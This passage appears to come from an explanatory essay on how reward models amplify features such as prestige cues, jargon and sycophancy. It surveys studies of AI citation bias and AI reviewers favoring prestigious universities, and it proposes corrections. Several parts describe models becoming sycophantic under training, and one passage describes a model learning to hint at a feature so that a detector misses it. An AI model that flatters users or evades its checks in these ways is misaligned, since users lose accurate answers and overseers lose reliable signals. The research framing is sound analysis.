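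A developer who checks only average rewards can get the direction of change wrong when training is strong. Suppose a mention usually brings a reward of 0 but brings 10 in one case out of 100, and proposals without a mention always get 0.5. The average reward with a mention is only 0.1, so weak training makes mentions rarer. Under stronger training, at β = 1, the rare rewards of 10 outweigh everything else, and mentions rise from 10 to 94 percent of proposals.

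The gap in rewards comes only from preference pairs in which one output has the feature and the other lacks it. Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the output with the feature in each such pair, then average the results. If a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the preferences exactly, a positive average means that the model will, on average, give a higher reward to the output with the feature. For instance, if 60 percent of people choose the proposal with the famous laboratory in every such pair, the gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

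Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, using factual questions in which a user hinted at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Open reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

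The formula applies to any feature of an output, so in principle it covers prestige cues. Meta's trial with hearts is one real case outside sycophancy that fits the formula, since farewells attracted hearts and training made farewells more common. A developer could test whether a citation-trained reward model would magnify prestige cues by scoring the same proposals with and without phrases that suggest a leading laboratory or a very large experiment.

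Prestige differs from sycophancy in two ways. First, agreeing with a false belief is always a mistake, but a prestige cue such as a large experiment may indicate better work, so its spread isn't necessarily a fault. Second, a model can magnify only the cues it controls. An idea generator chooses topics, wording and claims, but not whose name appears on the paper.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because people favor replies that match their own beliefs. Thumbs-up ratings, including those OpenAI used in the GPT-4o update, come from the person who asked.

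### What reward models respond to

A reward model might still learn what people value if it could distinguish merit from the features that usually accompany it. Two tests suggest that models often learn those features instead.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one of these features while keeping the rest about the same. They rewrote the plain versions too, so that signs of rewriting would not distinguish the two. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Averaged over the features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

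The disagreement rate is hard to interpret on its own, because if people were almost evenly split on a pair, the majority choice would be close to random and even an excellent model would often disagree with it. The opposite signs of the two correlations are better evidence that the reward model had learned something people didn't want.

The training data suggest how this can happen. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18, but if two answers differ only in jargon, that gap puts the one with jargon ahead every time. Jargon may have accompanied better answers in the original data, much as fame accompanies good science, and the model then rewarded jargon even when the answer was no better.

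The *Deep Value Benchmark* of Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) starts with examples that fit both explanations. It gives a language model examples in which a user always prefers, say, an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The benchmark then swaps the styles, so that the harm-avoiding option is informal and the justice-promoting option is formal, and the model must predict the user's choice. Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, only 30 percent of predictions followed the underlying value.

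More examples didn't raise the rate, which was 31 percent after five and 30 percent after 40, as expected if every example fits both explanations. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33 percent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent. The rate varied by value and reached 51 percent for tradition.

Because the examples don't determine a right answer, a score below 50 percent shows which explanation the models favor when they have to guess, rather than an error of logic. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could predict a user's choices when told which value the user held, but they didn't test whether people could infer that value from the examples. They also tested models that drew conclusions from examples in a prompt, rather than reward models trained on millions of pairs, and the confound in their examples was perfect, which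 is rare in real data.

Despite those limits, the benchmark closely resembles a list of prizes. If a jury's winners are always both original and famous, the list doesn't show which quality mattered. An affiliation or a fashionable topic is easier to detect in a text than originality, so a model with the same tendency would probably learn to detect those instead.

### Models that favor the already cited

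A biased reward model becomes a larger problem if its choices enter the record that trains the next one. Suppose paper A has twice as many citations as an equally good paper B, and a model cites them in the ratio 2^k to 1. With k = 1, it reproduces the old ratio. With k = 1.5, it cites A 2.8 times as often as B. If a new model with the same k learned only from those citations, its ratio would be 4.8 to 1, and the next model's would be 10.4 to 1. With k = 0.5, the ratio would shrink from 2 to 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 over three successive models. Real records also contain older citations and people's own choices, which slow the process in either direction.

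The evidence suggests that language models exaggerate people's preference for citing well-known papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers ten models cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, while the medians in their fields were between 50 and 100. Because people also favor well-known papers, comparing the models' choices with human ones is more informative. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers about language technology and had six models fill the gaps. The models chose papers 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors had chosen for the same kind of citation.

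Part of that gap may arise because the models had to recall references from memory, without a list of candidates. Depending on the model, Liu and colleagues could match only 39.5 to 81.9 percent of the references to real publications. If models misremember obscure papers more often than famous ones, dropping the unmatched references makes the models' choices look more famous than they were.

Citation sentences written by the models also expressed disagreement with earlier work less often than those written by people. Between 10.7 and 17.2 percent of the models' sentences contrasted a paper with another view, compared with 19 percent of the human ones. A citation count includes criticism as well as praise, so it can overstate esteem. Someone who read the models' sentences to correct for that would find less criticism than researchers intended.

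Not every tendency strengthens the existing order. Liu and colleagues found that models cited people further from the author's own network of collaborators, which could weaken the effect of personal connections. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models strongly favored highly cited papers and prestigious journals. It also describes other studies in which gender and country biases were weaker than in human citations. Algaba and colleagues found that models preferred recent papers, while Liu and colleagues found that they preferred older ones.

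AI reviewers could add to the loop by deciding what gets published. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini assess ten published papers attributed to invented researchers at Harvard, Stanford or two much less prestigious universities nearby. In every field, the model gave the same papers lower quality scores when they were attributed to the less prestigious universities. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly wasn't significant under stricter statistical tests. All ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so the study provides little evidence about borderline work, where a small difference in scores is most likely to change the decision.

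Models don't always favor people of higher status, however. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) asked five models to play a professor who can share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of several people. Most models favored PhD candidates over tenured professors. The three large commercial models favored people from the Global South, mainly those from poorer countries, while the two small open models favored people from the Global North. Training can evidently lead a model to favor people of lower status as well as higher, although AlDahoul and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of model size, training data and safety training.

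In the pilot study, the models granted every request when requests came one at a time. The preferences appeared only when helping one person meant refusing another. Prizes and journal places are scarce in the same way, so a developer who tests a model only on requests that don't compete with each other may miss its biases.

None of these studies follows a model's choices into the literature and then into another model's training, so they support separate parts of the loop but don't show the whole loop operating. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* by Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) comes closest. It added papers written by models to a pool over 12 rounds. When a model saw one of the original human papers, its chance of citing that paper rose from 33 to 63 percent on average, because the paper faced weaker competition. But the human papers' share of all citations fell from 100 to 15.6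 percent as new papers were added. The models' preferences neither weakened nor strengthened. The researchers chose at random which papers each model saw, so the experiment left out the extra exposure that much-cited papers normally get, which usually drives the Matthew effect.

### Matching and blinding

The simplest correction is to compare works that differ only in merit and to hide the marks of status. In the example with 100 proposals, removing half the variance in prominence would raise the winner's merit from 1.77 to 2.05. There is also experimental evidence that hiding names reduces the influence of status on reviewers. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

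Hiding names is harder with a language model, which may have been trained on the paper. Howell and colleagues removed the names from ten papers, but GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them. Although the journal versions appeared after the model's training data ended, earlier drafts and press coverage had revealed who wrote them. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognized them.

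Even successful blinding doesn't remove the preferences that models share. In the first round of their experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues showed 11 models random sets of 30 real papers on one technical topic, with invented authors, random dates and no citation counts. Each model could cite up to ten. The most cited tenth of papers received between 23 and 30 percent of the citations, compared with 15.6 percent expected by chance. The same papers did well when other models had reworded them, so the preference came mostly from their content. The models favored core methods and theory over applications.

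Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no such concentration. This might mean the models' preference is peculiar to them, but one expert completed 41 of the 53 sets, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. The study also doesn't measure which papers were better. The models may have learned what the field used to cite, or their shared preference may reflect a sensible standard for what is useful to cite.

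Matching throws away data. Tong and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of citation pairs for training but only a few hundred test pairs that shared an author. Matching also can't remove an advantage that has already improved the work.

Developers can create matched pairs instead of searching for them. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra pairs that labeled the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their performance on a general test stayed about the same. A developer could similarly add pairs of proposals that differ only in a prestige cue. This works only for cues someone has thought of, and most of the disagreement remained even for five known features.

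### Subtracting past recognition

If recognition is a sum of merit, past recognition and connections, a developer could estimate how much past recognition contributes and take it out. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction of this kind for sycophancy, and the same mathematics applies to any feature that one can detect:

corrected reward = reward − λ × g

with

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among outputs that have the feature and m₀ is the average among outputs that lack it. If the formula gives a negative number, λ is zero. In the example where mentioning a famous laboratory adds 0.5 to the reward, λ is 0.5, and the share of proposals with a mention stays at 10 percent. Of all the ways to keep the feature from spreading, this one changes the trained model least.

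The correction only prevents bias from increasing, so any bias the original model had remains. It also depends on a reliable detector, and a model trained against a detector can learn to express the same thing in ways the detector misses, such as hinting at a famous laboratory without naming it. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy.

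Correcting for past recognition can also remove too much. Suppose merit and fame each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the reward is their sum. Subtracting one point for each point of fame would leave only merit. But a developer who can't see merit might estimate the effect of fame by comparing the rewards of more and less famous candidates. Each extra point of fame goes with 1.5 points of reward, because famous candidates also have more merit on average. If the developer subtracts 1.5 points for each point of fame, the top-scoring candidate out of 100 has a merit of 2.17 on average, the same as with no correction, but the errors now hurt famous candidates instead of unknown ones.

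To avoid this, the developer needs to estimate the influence of fame from random gifts or near-misses. An estimate from one place may not apply in another. An early grant, for example, helped much more in the Dutch programme than in the other 14. The correction also assumes that the influence of fame is an error, and measuring the size of that influence can't show that it is.

### Randomizing exposure

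A platform can prevent some of the distortion by deciding at random what people see and hiding earlier votes. Each vote then reflects a separate judgment, as it did for the listeners in the music experiment who saw no download counts. Where the process can't be started over, averaging several runs that happened independently has a similar effect. In the example of 100 proposals, if prominence came entirely from luck in a single run, averaging eight runs would raise the winner's merit from 1.77 to 2.36.

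Showing items to random viewers means that people see many things they don't like. About 100 random viewers are needed to estimate an item's approval rate to within 10 percentage points, so a site with 10,000 new items would need a million viewings. It could limit the harm by reserving a small share of each user's feed for random items and training only on reactions to those. A developer who only collects old citations or votes can't do this, because nobody can go back and show the items to different readers.

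Random exposure removes the advantage of being seen first, but it doesn't change what people or models prefer. Every paper in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment had an equal chance of being shown, and the models still concentrated their citations. On a social media site with equal exposure, a large group would still outvote a small one, and a clever insult might win more votes than a careful correction.

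### Agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to misleading posts, deals with outvoting by looking for agreement among people who usually disagree. A note needs more than a majority. It appears only if contributors with different records of past ratings find it helpful. In simplified form, the system explains each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's general appeal + (rater's side × note's side)

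The last term captures support that comes from only one side, and the system decides whether to show the note based on its general appeal.

Suppose 80 percent of a site's users belong to one side. An attack on the other side gets 90 percent approval from this majority and 5 percent from the minority. A careful explanation gets 65 percent from the majority and 60 percent from the minority. The attack has higher overall approval, 73 percent to 64. A reward for agreement across the two sides would favor the explanation.

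This approach corrects for group loyalty, but only where the division between groups shows up in the ratings. It would do little about fame if both sides are impressed by the same famous people, because combining judges removes only the biases they don't share. The experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues illustrates this problem using language models as raters. The models came from competing companies, yet models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same one. The best mixture of models still had about 55 percent of the average single model's excess agreement about which papers to cite.

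A system that rewards only what different groups agree on would also undervalue things that matter a great deal to one group and little to another, such as a minority's religious music or a specialist's proof. It would give a low score to a true claim that one side refuses to accept, too.

### Learning one person's judgment

A developer can learn what one person values instead of looking for what everyone approves of. Fan and colleagues asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposals. Their system starts with a general model of scientific judgment, which scores proposals on qualities such as novelty and depth. It then uses 15 comparisons from each researcher to adjust how much each quality counts, and adds rules for special cases.

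They tested the system on ten further comparisons per researcher, giving more weight to those the researcher felt sure about. As in the tests by Tong and colleagues, a prediction had to be right in both orders. The system scored 0.693, while the best competing method scored 0.642. But the general model scored 0.680 before learning anything about the individual, so personal data added a gain equivalent to roughly one of the 70 test comparisons. A version built on a weaker language model gained more, rising from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 after 15.

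Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single ranking could predict both sets of choices. A trial with 20 researchers from several fields compared the personalized system with a simpler one. When the two systems ranked proposals differently and users engaged more with one system's choice, they favored the personalized system 68 percent of the time. Engagement means inspecting, refining or adopting a proposal, so this result doesn't show that the proposals led to better research.

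Fifteen comparisons take little effort, but they weren't enough to remove the influence of the starting model. The final score was 0.644 when Fan and colleagues started with the citation-trained judge built by Tong and colleagues, and 0.583 when they started with a general-purpose judge. A bias in the general model can therefore survive personalization, and so can the researcher's own bias. A researcher who is impressed by famous laboratories will choose those laboratories' proposals, and the system will learn to do the same.

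### Leanings that come from the base model

All of these corrections work on the record or on the reward learned from it, but a reward model can also inherit biases from the language model it is usually built from, which has already learned from a huge amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave more weight to words about individual achievement and freedom.

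The difference appeared even between models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. Christian and colleagues traced it to the original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. One-word answers differ greatly from the judgments a prize jury makes, so the size of the effect on such judgments is unknown.

Even if a list of prizes is perfectly fair, two developers who train different base models on it could reach different conclusions about what the jury values. Training several base models on the same list would expose these differences, which can't have come from the jury. Agreement between the models would be less conclusive, since they may have been pretrained on much of the same text.
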